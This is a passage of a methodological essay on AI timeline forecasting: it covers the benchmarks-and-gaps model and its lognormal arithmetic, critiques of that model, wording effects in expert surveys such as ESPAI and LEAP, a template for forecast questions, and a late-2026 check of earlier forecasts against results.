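The sums at the bottom of the table are useful for comparing forecasters, but they are not forecasts of the total. The model treats the gaps as lognormal, except for time horizon, which came from its own simulation. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity, here the number of months, follows a bell curve. The distribution has no values below zero and a long tail of large ones.

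Lifland's interval for feedback, 0.8 to 45 months, shows how much the tail matters. The median is the geometric mean of the two ends:

√(0.8 × 45) = 6 months

The spread of the logarithm is

σ = ln(45 / 0.8) / (2 × 1.2816) ≈ 1.57

where 1.2816 is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to its 90th percentile. The mean is then

6 × exp(σ² / 2) ≈ 21 months

The gap closes within six months half of the time, but very slow cases raise the average to more than 18 months. The medians of Lifland's six lognormal gaps add up to about 25 months, and the means to about 68.

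Adding the medians of several gaps usually doesn't give the median of the total, although means can be added this way. Suppose two independent gaps each have a median of 6 months and an interval of 0.8 to 45 months. The medians add up to 12 months, but the median of the total is about 18, because either gap could turn out to be very long. The only reliable way to get the median of a total is to simulate it. A computer draws a value for each gap, adds them up, repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle result.

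The mean also has a weakness, because it depends on the upper tail of a distribution that nobody has measured. If Lifland had put the upper end of his feedback interval at 90 months instead of 45 and kept the median at six, the mean would have risen to about 56 months.

The totals are also in months of progress at the 2024 pace, not calendar months. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI would speed up AI research as the gaps closed. In Lifland's median case, algorithms would be improving about 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder arrived. Growth in computing power, which they treated as the other half of AI progress, would not speed up in the same way. By a rough calculation with these medians, his 43 months of progress would take about 22 calendar months, a reduction larger than any single gap in his table.

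With everything included, the method gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three then allowed for things outside the model, such as political trouble, and moved their medians to 2030, 2028 and 2033.

### Correlated and unknown gaps

If AI turns out to be bad at working without feedback, it may well be bad at handling large codebases too, because both could depend on planning. The simulation therefore samples the gaps jointly, with a correlation of 0.7 between their underlying normal variables. When one gap falls in the slowest tenth of its distribution, any other gap does so about 47% of the time, compared with 10% if they were independent.

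Correlation doesn't change the mean total, but it makes very short and very long totals more common and lowers the median. If the two 0.8-to-45-month gaps always moved together, the median of their total would be 12 months instead of 18. A forecaster who ignores correlation will therefore give a median that is too late and a range that is too narrow. The 0.7 figure was a judgement, though. A project with more time could ask experts how they would change their estimate of one gap after learning that another had taken three years.

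The last row of the table allows for gaps that the forecasters hadn't thought of. This allowance makes up 13% of Lifland's sum, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. Schwarz's leading candidate for an unforeseen difficulty was communication between agents, because a team of programmers has to agree on who does what and then fit the parts together. Once someone has identified a difficulty like this, it would be better to give it its own row and test, and keep the allowance for those still unidentified.

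### Objections and replies

Critics pointed out that new gaps have tended to appear once the old ones closed. In 2018, for example, someone listing the steps from pronoun puzzles to a useful research assistant would probably have left out the problem of invented references, because no model yet wrote well enough to produce convincing ones. Lifland accepted this point but thought earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from the real goal than RE-Bench was. He also rejected a proposal to add the ability to come up with new research ideas, because a superhuman coder by definition only has to carry out other people's ideas.

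His reply on research ideas seems right for this target. The critics have the stronger argument on unknown gaps, since an allowance of 9% or 13% is small for a field in which experts so often misjudge what matters. But forecasters may also make the opposite error and include gaps that close without anyone working on them, as several limitations from Cremer's interviews seem to have closed. Just making the allowance larger would therefore be too simple. The lower end of its range should perhaps be below zero, which a lognormal doesn't permit.

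Another objection is that the numbers are mostly intuition. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that their estimates for every gap except time horizon and cost were much less rigorous, and that no benchmark yet existed for checking their predictions.

A computational physicist who went through the model's code in 2025 made more technical criticisms, including that the simulation didn't use the curve shown in the forecast. That curve was fitted to past RE-Bench scores and pointed to saturation in 2026, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland's interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland replied that the curve had informed these dates and that adjusting a trend by judgement is legitimate, but he agreed that the write-up should have made this clearer. Readers who saw the curve could easily have thought the result relied on more data than it did.

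The critic also objected that the curve assumed a maximum score of around 2. Without that assumption, the same data suggested that progress had almost stopped, at a score well below 1. Lifland answered that solutions scoring 1 already existed, so a lower ceiling made no sense. The score of 1.13 at the end of 2025 supports him on this point.

The most serious mathematical criticism concerned the growth of time horizons. The forecasters gave a 40% to 45% probability to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months (4.5 / 0.1), so the time horizon becomes infinite within four years whatever its starting point. Lifland defended some acceleration, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one day to ten, but he conceded that the exact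 curve was fairly arbitrary.

This acceleration matters a great deal for the simpler model that Lifland and Jurkovic published alongside this one, which extends the time horizon to a superhuman coder. It matters much less for the benchmarks and gaps model, where the time horizon has to double only about five times. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take 15 months at a steady pace and about 12 with the acceleration.

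Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the RE-Bench stage could perhaps be dropped, since METR's data on time horizons gave them a starting point in the present. But they still thought their model was the best available, and that leaving out an important factor because data are scarce would also be a mistake. The critic thought a complicated model needed more evidence than a simple one, and advised people to make plans that would hold up under many forecasts. These positions are closer than they sound, because a rough model can help show which assumption matters most without being a good reason to expect a particular year.

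### What replaced the method

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, which moved his median from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, which added eight months, was to allow for diminishing returns, because each improvement in software tends to take more research than the last.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the benchmarks and gaps method and has no list of gaps. It extends METR's trend in time horizons to a new milestone, the automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff but doesn't have to be 30 times as fast. Forecasters choose the time horizon this system would need, and those who worry about feedback or large codebases can choose a longer one. The model then adjusts the trend for changes in computing power, research staff and help from AI.

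With Lifland's settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in about 2032. He and his colleagues found that it differed from their earlier time-horizon model by about five years at most. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before full automation, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Another two came from assuming slower growth in computing power and staff, and from counting the computing power that experiments need. Only about one year came from new estimates of parameters such as the growth of time horizons. The comparison didn't include the gaps, but it suggests that errors in estimating how fast progress speeds up can matter more than anything in the list of missing abilities.

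Lifland's forecast still allowed for unknown gaps. The model's median for an automated coder was late 2030, but he moved his own to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of data.

The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo changed his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland changed his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had kept growing fast with new models. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that change alone brings the milestone about six months closer. He had no test result showing that one year was enough, so the new threshold is as much a judgement as the numbers in the old table.

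By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project considered this uncertainty a huge weakness and added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on company revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present and 20 for an automated coder, with the part above 1 doubling every five months. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

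5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

This is simpler than using seven gaps, but the starting value is hard to measure. METR had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but thought this was too low because of who took part. Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.2 gives 33 months, and starting from 4 gives 13 months.

All three approaches gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people chose the numbers for all three. They acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

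The newer forecasting models may well produce better dates, but they are less useful for deciding what to watch. If coding uplift stops growing, the uplift figure won't show whether AI systems are struggling because they can't work without feedback or because they get lost in large codebases. Someone who wants early warning still needs tests for the separate gaps.

### Putting times on a causal map

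Cremer and Whittlestone suggested that later work could add timescales to causal maps. They also warned that numbers can give a false sense of certainty when the question is very broad, so a narrow target such as automated coding is probably the best place to start.

The organisers would first have to say how arrows combine. Suppose that arrows from memory and planning both lead to long projects, and that the waits for the two abilities are independent, each with a median of six months and an interval of 0.8 to 45 months. The median wait for long projects is then about 14 months if they need both abilities, but about two and a half months if either one is enough. An ordinary causal map looks the same in both cases, so experts need to mark which they mean.

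They also need to say whether work on two gaps can happen at the same time. The benchmarks-and-gaps method handles this by asking how much of each gap would remain after the earlier ones had closed, which is why Lifland gave parallel projects only 1.4 months. It is easy to forget this condition and estimate each gap from today's systems, but adding those estimates would count some work twice.

Experts can disagree even about which of two milestones leads to the other. In December 2025, Kokotajlo named continual learning and data efficiency (learning from few examples) as the two most plausible remaining limitations of current methods, but he wasn't sure that AI needed either one to automate AI research. Developers might get by with frequent retraining, large files of notes and lessons from thousands of agents at once. He expected automated research to produce the missing breakthroughs soon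 afterwards, so on a map of milestones his arrow would run from automated research to continual learning. Someone who thinks that research requires learning on the job would draw the arrow the other way and treat continual learning as a canary, or early warning, of automated research. If Kokotajlo's order is right, that warning would come after AI research had already been automated.

When experts disagree like this, the organisers can keep both maps and track a milestone from each. Whenever a system closes a gap, they should also record the date and the number of months each expert had predicted. After ten or so gaps, they could check how often the actual number of months fell inside the experts' 80% intervals, and widen future intervals if it did so only five times out of ten.

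## Asking for dates and probabilities

An organiser can ask a panel to date a milestone in two standard ways. The first fixes the probability and asks for the year, as in "By what year is there a 50% chance that an AI will pass this test?", while the second fixes the year and asks for the probability, as in "How likely is it that an AI will pass this test by 2035?" Someone with a settled opinion who answers "2035" to the first question should answer "50%" to the second. But when survey organisers put one form to half of a large group of researchers and the other form to the rest, the two halves' forecasts can differ by decades.

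### The size of the effect

The best evidence comes from ESPAI, a survey that 2,778 authors of AI papers answered in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) reports the results. The organisers gave a random half of the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for a milestone to reach each one. The other half got three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. Each respondent answered the same form of question throughout, to avoid confusion.

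The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The chance reached 50% after 17 years among people given probabilities and asked for years, and after 34 years among people given periods and asked for probabilities. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reports the same conflict in the raw answers. The median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years in the first group. In the second group, the median chance was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years.

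Grace and her co-authors don't know whether asking for dates or for probabilities gives more accurate answers, so they gave the two equal weight. Respondents may take hints from the numbers in the question. A list of 10, 20 and 40 years suggests that 40 years is a long but reasonable wait, while asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it eventually will. Organisers could test this by offering some respondents 5, 10 and 20 years instead.

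The combined forecast was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. This 13-year shift was the survey's most striking result, though it is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two forms of the question. The shift is still informative because the organisers used the same wording and the same mix of forms both times. But a difference between ESPAI's date and another survey's could easily reflect only the difference in wording.

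ESPAI's respondents also estimated when 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, would become feasible for AI. Each person got four tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible once a leading laboratory could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. This definition keeps business decisions out of the forecast, but it makes the forecast hard to settle. Nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done, so a milestone needs to require a demonstration of the task.

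### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

ESPAI put a second question about human-level AI to a different random group. The question was when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every task. This is odd, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job made up of those tasks.

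*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations for the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could account for some of the gap, but respondents would have to expect extraordinary disruption for it to explain all 69 years. Some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

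The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents gave dates for four of them (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job they thought would be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. The most common category for that job was computing and mathematics, which includes the respondents' own work. An organiser could check by asking some people to name the hardest *task* before they estimate when all tasks will be automated. If their forecast moved most of the way to 2116, the order would be responsible.

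The 2116 date also averages over sharply divided answers. Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. When Adamczewski plotted the individual probabilities for 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The 50% average therefore reflects a field with two camps more than a typical researcher who thinks the odds are even.

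Adamczewski recommended merging the questions about tasks and occupations into one estimate, which came out at 2073, because readers otherwise choose the date they prefer. Of seven later papers that cited either date, six gave only the one for tasks. The problem is real, but 2073 depends on giving two conflicting wordings equal weight, and a reader who sees only that year won't know they conflicted. Printing both dates in the same sentence, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, seems safer. He also suggested giving the dates for a 20% and an 80% chance (2048 and 2103 in his merged estimate) instead of a single year, which is easier to accept.

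### Asking the same people again

The forecast date can change between surveys either because researchers have changed their minds or because different researchers have answered. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues could separate these two explanations because they contacted all 352 people who had taken the 2016 round of ESPAI. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to 2016 answers to the same form of the question.

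Those 49 people moved their combined date for a 50% chance of human-level AI from 2062 to 2076. That put it 46 years away in 2016 and 57 years away in 2019, though the change was not statistically significant in so small a group. New respondents in 2019 gave 2060, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 sample, so comparing only those two figures would suggest that opinion had hardly moved. However, the 2019 newcomers were asked about a slightly easier goal.

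Only 14% of the researchers who replied twice had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Researchers educated in Asia tend to expect human-level AI sooner, so this difference could have made both of the panel's dates too late. The change between the two dates is less affected, because each person's second answer is compared with their own first answer.

The 2019 survey also repeated the experiment with the two forms of the question. People who were given probabilities and asked for years gave timelines 57% shorter than people who were given years and asked for probabilities.

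### Percentages and odds

Changing the answer format can matter far more for unlikely events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those asked for a percentage gave a median answer of 5%. Others were shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second, as Yarrow Bouchard (2025) points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*.

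The two versions differed in format and examples, so we can't tell which mattered. Among readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one blamed the very small numbers in the examples, while another thought people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections. Giving one group odds without examples and another group percentages with examples would separate the two effects.

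Some of the variation may have causes other than format. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two earlier surveys that used identical wording, each with more than 200 people from the same online marketplace. The median answers were 1% and 0.00001%. Perhaps most members of the public have no stable number in mind for such a question.

It isn't clear how far this applies to experts. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised its staff, and expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible. AI Impacts makes a good argument that the effect can't explain ESPAI's median of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, because a researcher who meant one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%. But nobody seems to have run the odds experiment on AI researchers, though it would be cheap.

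Most milestones have probabilities between 5% and 95%, where the answer format should matter less. It matters more for early deadlines, such as the chance that a system will pass a very hard test by next spring. For these, organisers should allow answers like 0.2% and take care over how they combine them. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, which gives an average of 5.5%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the average only falls to 5.05%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. The geometric mean is better if the second forecaster meant 0.1% literally, but worse if she was just expressing strong doubt.

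### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The examples so far involve two wordings of roughly the same question, but in November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers to one question as if they answered another.

The LEAP panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The survey then asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* and the full report by Murphy and colleagues presented this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would occur.

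Bouchard's first objection, in mid-November, was that even the slow scenario was so ambitious that it would pull everyone's answers upward. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Bouchard wanted a lowest scenario with little or no progress. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had *already* happened. Progress in programming since then has made that part of the scenario look much less ambitious, but Bouchard was right that you can't tell from one version of a question how much its wording affects the answers.

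On 20 November Bouchard added the objection that led to the correction. A predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might give that candidate an 80% or 90% chance of winning. The author had defended reporting the answers as probabilities because the panel's later judgment was the agreed way to settle the question. Bouchard couldn't persuade the institute, and the pseudonymous writer titotal took over the argument. By 2 December the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

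Suppose a panelist is 60% sure that progress will be rapid. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it is, and 10% to choose it if it isn't. The share she should expect is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%

This is so close to 60% that the error looks harmless. With other assumptions it isn't:

| Her probability of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
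|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 44% |
| 33% | 60% | 5% | 23% |
| 4% | 90% | 20% | 23% |

The last two people would both have given LEAP's average answer, although one thinks rapid progress is about eight times as likely as the other does.

The best answer also depends on the scoring. The panelist who is 60% sure expects a share of either 90% or 10%. If the organisers penalise the square of the error, as LEAP did, she should still answer 58%, but if they penalise the absolute error, she should answer 90%, the more likely outcome. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question. His mistake is understandable, because the question ran to three and a half pages and a footnote in the report described yet another version, about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

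The institute asked how the panel would vote because votes can be counted. A direct question about whether progress was rapid could not be scored, since people may never agree on the answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already described how slow feedback on accuracy makes long-range forecasting hard to improve. Ezra Karger also argued that asking about the panel helps with a stubborn expert who will say "rapid" whatever happens, because that expert can still predict his colleagues' votes.

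In reply, titotal said that one number can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% might think that rapid progress is as likely as not, or that the panelists will vote at random. The remedy is to ask directly for the probability of each scenario, and then what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. Organisers can score the second answer and learn what people think from the first. Karger also replied that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that he didn't think the criticism affected them much. That is fair, but this question came closest to asking how far AI would get by 2030, and readers were always likely to quote it.

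### Quantile forecasts

A quantile is the value that a forecaster thinks the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. If her 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for a milestone are 2028, 2032 and 2045, she thinks it has a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2045. ESPAI's fixed-probability form is therefore a quantile question. An organiser can also ask for quantiles of scores, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the best result on a benchmark at the end of next year.

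Several quantiles are much more useful than one date. Two people who both say 2032 may have very different views, with one giving a range of 2030 to 2035 and the other 2027 to 2090. With enough quantiles, organisers can also draw a curve and read off a probability for any date. *Forecasting AI Progress* adds that a curve covering every date avoids a scoring problem. Someone who thought an event would very probably happen by 7 July gets a bad score if it happens on 14 July, although most people would call that a good forecast.

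Fitting a curve can distort respondents' answers. ESPAI's analysts used a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so usually can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put that chance at 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that match all three points and found that the combined forecast barely changed, so the errors matter mainly when studying individual forecasts. Respondents never saw their own curves, and showing them would let people correct such errors.

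Asking for quantiles of dates is also a problem when the event may never happen. Someone who sees a 30% chance that AI will never pass a test can't name a year by which there is a 90% chance that it will have passed. LEAP avoided this in its AGI question by asking separately whether AGI would arrive before 2100.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 1,147 people designed to find out which format gives more reliable answers from the same person. Participants answered two sets of questions in the first survey and again in the fifth, with the formats swapped. A milestone project could copy this on a small scale by asking its panel the same question both ways a few weeks apart.

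### Conditional questions

In a conditional question, experts estimate how likely one event is if another happens. These questions are a good way to find out whether a milestone matters, because there is little reason to track a milestone that wouldn't change anyone's forecast.

In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would suddenly accelerate to three times its earlier pace, with some two-year period before 2029 matching the growth of the six years from 2018 to 2024. The two organizations measured progress by "effective compute", which is how much more computing power developers would have needed to get the same improvement with the old algorithms.

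The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The organisers then asked everyone to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The experts' median became 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%, so the gap between the groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5. Supposing a high score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take a day or less, made little difference because many participants already expected one by 2027. Month-long projects look like a much better milestone than RE-Bench for this disagreement.

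The experts' answer is harder to interpret than it seems. Perhaps they thought the month-long projects had little to do with acceleration. Or perhaps they already expected AI to succeed at them. An expert who was 95% sure of success, and gave acceleration a 20.5% chance in that case, could think that failure would cut the chance to 10.5% and still give 20% overall:

0.95 × 20.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 20%

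To tell these experts apart, organisers have to ask how likely the condition is and how likely the later event would be if the condition were not met.

A conditional probability also doesn't show that one event would cause the other. News that AI had finished month-long projects would be evidence of fast progress in general, and this alone could raise a forecaster's probability for the other event. Conditional answers can therefore help identify early warnings, but they don't justify drawing an arrow between the two events on a causal map.

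METR called the results only suggestive. With eight experts, one person's change of mind can move the median, and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently. In the pilot, the experts' median probabilities for four extreme social outcomes, including world energy use doubling in a year, were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold acceleration, but they stayed far apart.

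Organisers should compare conditional forecasts for the same date. LEAP's panelists estimated what the average American chatbot user would want to be paid to give up AI for a month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives about $450 for 2026 and, if progress is rapid, $1,500 for 2030. We can't attribute the whole difference to rapid progress, because the two estimates are also four years apart.

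### Who should supply the dates

ESPAI's organisers say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Experts could therefore name the milestones and leave the dates to trained forecasters. This would also require less patience from the experts. About half of the experts in the institute's 2022 tournament dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

A superforecaster's record usually comes from questions that closed within about two years, but a milestone may be fifteen years away. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also gave lower probabilities than experts to the AI progress that followed. Organisers can't count on discussion to bring the two groups' forecasts closer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of argument, with rewards for persuading others, barely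 changed either group's forecasts.

A better division of labour is for experts to write a one-page briefing on each milestone, giving the best result so far and its date, the results from the previous two years, and the strongest reasons for expecting the milestone soon or late. Trained forecasters, and any experts who are willing, would then give dates. Organisers should publish the two groups' dates separately, at least until enough milestones have arrived to show which group deserves more weight. Milestones expected within a year or two are especially useful for this comparison, even if they are of little interest in themselves.

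### A template

The wording below uses the 40-hour software projects from earlier. An organiser would replace the first paragraph for each new milestone.

> The milestone is reached when the testers report that an AI system on sale to the public has completed at least 188 of the 200 projects on its first attempt. The full rules and the best result so far, with its date, are attached.
>
> A. What is the chance that this happens by the end of 2100? You may use decimals.
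>
> B. If it does happen by then, by what dates does the chance reach 10%, 50% and 90%?
>
> C. Without assuming that it will happen, what are the chances that it happens by the end of 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2035?
>
> D. Choose a later event that you care about, such as AI doing most AI research by 2035. How likely is it if the milestone is reached by the end of 2030? How likely is it if the milestone is not reached by then?
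>
> E. What is your main reason, and what result in the next year would change your dates most?

In a large survey, organisers can measure the effect of the form by giving half of the respondents A and B and the other half C. A panel of 25 is too small to split this way, so everyone should answer all three, with a random half starting from C. The software can then multiply A by the chances in B, as with LEAP's dates for AGI, and compare the results with C. If someone's answers to A and B imply 40% for 2030 but she wrote 60% in C, the software should show her both numbers and prompt her to choose the one closer to what she thinks. Organisers should keep both the first and the revised answers.

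If the organisers want to compare answers for D, they should give everyone on the panel the same later event. If a vote will settle the milestone, they also need to ask each forecaster what share of the panel would vote yes if she herself thought the milestone had been reached.

Before sending out the questions, the organisers should write the sentence they expect to publish, with invented numbers, and check that the answers would support it. Answers to question C would support "The median forecaster gives a 40% chance by 2030, and the middle half of forecasters range from 15% to 65%", but none of the questions would support "Forecasters expect it in 2032".

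## Checking the forecasts and the limitations against events

By late 2026, many of the limitations that Cremer's interviewees had named could be checked, along with some of the forecasts that other groups had made since.

### Ten limitations from the 2019–2020 interviews

The table lists ten of the 40 limitations, with the nearest measure for each and a judgement of where it stood in late 2026.

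| Limitation | Nearest measure | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | BLiMP, pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical | Overcome |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD 2.0 for short passages, QuALITY for long ones | Overcome |
| Visual question answering | VQA v2, questions about photographs | Overcome for ordinary photographs |
| Mathematical reasoning | FrontierMath, and proofs of open problems | Overcome |
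| Causal reasoning | LEAP's planned vote on shallow reasoning | Partly overcome |
| Learning from little data | Beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of play | Partly overcome |
| Uncertainty estimation | ForecastBench, probabilities of future events | Partly overcome |
| Continual learning | LEAP's planned vote on metacognition and continual learning | Open |
| Interpretability | Explaining moves in a game | Open |
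| Flexible memory | None that settles whether keeping notes counts | Never measurable as defined |

AI has overcome four of these ten limitations, but the ten are easier to test than most of the list, so this doesn't mean that AI has overcome 16 of the 40.

The complaint about grammar was that networks couldn't build and parse sentences using grammatical rules. It may have rested on the idea that people would have to supply the rules. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had already rejected that idea in a 2018 lecture, saying that systems worked much better when people built in no linguistic knowledge at all (quoted in a book excerpt in Fortune, 2026).

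In two cases, systems passed the human score on a benchmark while experts were still citing the related limitation. Systems passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension benchmark, in 2019, while Cremer was still interviewing. Either her experts hadn't heard, or they thought that answering questions about a paragraph fell short of comprehension. Systems passed the human score on VQA v2 in 2021, the year in which the OECD's experts doubted that AI could count half-hidden bottles.

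The best evidence on uncertainty estimation comes from forecasting. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. An agent can't do well on this benchmark without giving sensible probabilities. But a model might forecast elections well and still fail to detect when it is inventing a reference, so "partly overcome" seems the right description of this limitation.

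Whether an AI system learns from little data depends on which data one counts. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but only after training on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. ESPAI's Atari milestone at least specifies how much practice the system gets on each game.

There is less evidence on causal reasoning. Models often give good answers about what would happen if something changed, but people still disagree, as Cremer's interviewees did, about whether those answers come from a causal model of the world. Interpretability has a similar problem, because a model's fluent explanation of a move may not match the calculation that produced it.

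The mixed pattern matters for anyone using mathematics as an early warning. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) asked whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a canary for dangerously advanced AI. Cremer and Whittlestone did not include mathematical reasoning among the three candidate canaries they picked from their map. Leaving it out looks reasonable so far, because AI mastered mathematics without first becoming able to learn continually, and we have little sign yet that mastering mathematics will lead to continual learning.

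### An early argument about whether the list was dated

Readers began arguing about the list's age soon after Cremer published it. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, pointed out that the interviews predated GPT-3 and the image models CLIP and DALL-E, and called some of the quotations "endearingly obsolete". His example was an optimist's prediction that training networks on code from GitHub, with a technique called convolutional attention, would help bring about superintelligence. Branwen found the convolutions funny but thought the optimist was right about the code. He guessed that the pessimists would say the same things more angrily if interviewed again.

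Cremer replied that nobody's position had depended on a few papers, so one year's progress could not clearly favor either camp. She wrote that both camps held some views that no result could yet refute, and added that the experts had been neither loud nor angry.

By 2023 another reader thought that AI had overcome most of the limitations on the list. Branwen was right that the specific limitations were quickly becoming outdated, but Cremer was also right about the underlying disagreement, since a pessimist who thinks deep learning lacks some vital insight can concede that it can handle grammar and mathematics and point to continual learning instead. That defence is much stronger if the pessimist named continual learning in advance, but readers can't check this because Cremer's anonymised list doesn't link each limitation to the person who raised it.

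### LEAP's forecasts

The next table compares forecasts by LEAP's median expert with results so far. LEAP collected the forecasts between summer 2025 and spring 2026.

| Question | Median expert | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33%, soon after the survey |
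| Longest METR time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% chance by the end of 2027, 60% by 2040 | Proofs in September and November 2026 |

The FrontierMath comparison is valid only if both figures refer to the same problems. The forecast that Murphy and colleagues report covers Tiers 1–3 and excludes Tier 4, whose problems take experts weeks or months. Todd gives the 94% without naming the tiers in his text, but his score of 40% for the end of 2025 matches the 40.7% that Epoch AI reports for one set of problems. A quarter of that set is at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. Tiers 1–3 have the same proportions, so Todd's 94% very probably covers them too.

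The two figures might still not be fully comparable, because LEAP relies on Epoch AI's measurements and companies' own results can be higher. For example, OpenAI measured o3 at about 25% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI's best figure was about 18.7%. But unless the 94% is at least 19 points too high, AI has already passed the experts' forecast for 2030.

The best score was 19% when LEAP wrote the question in April 2025. The median expert therefore expected the score to rise by about 10 points a year, but it rose by about 53 points a year. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030. Members of the public did worse, with a median of 50%.

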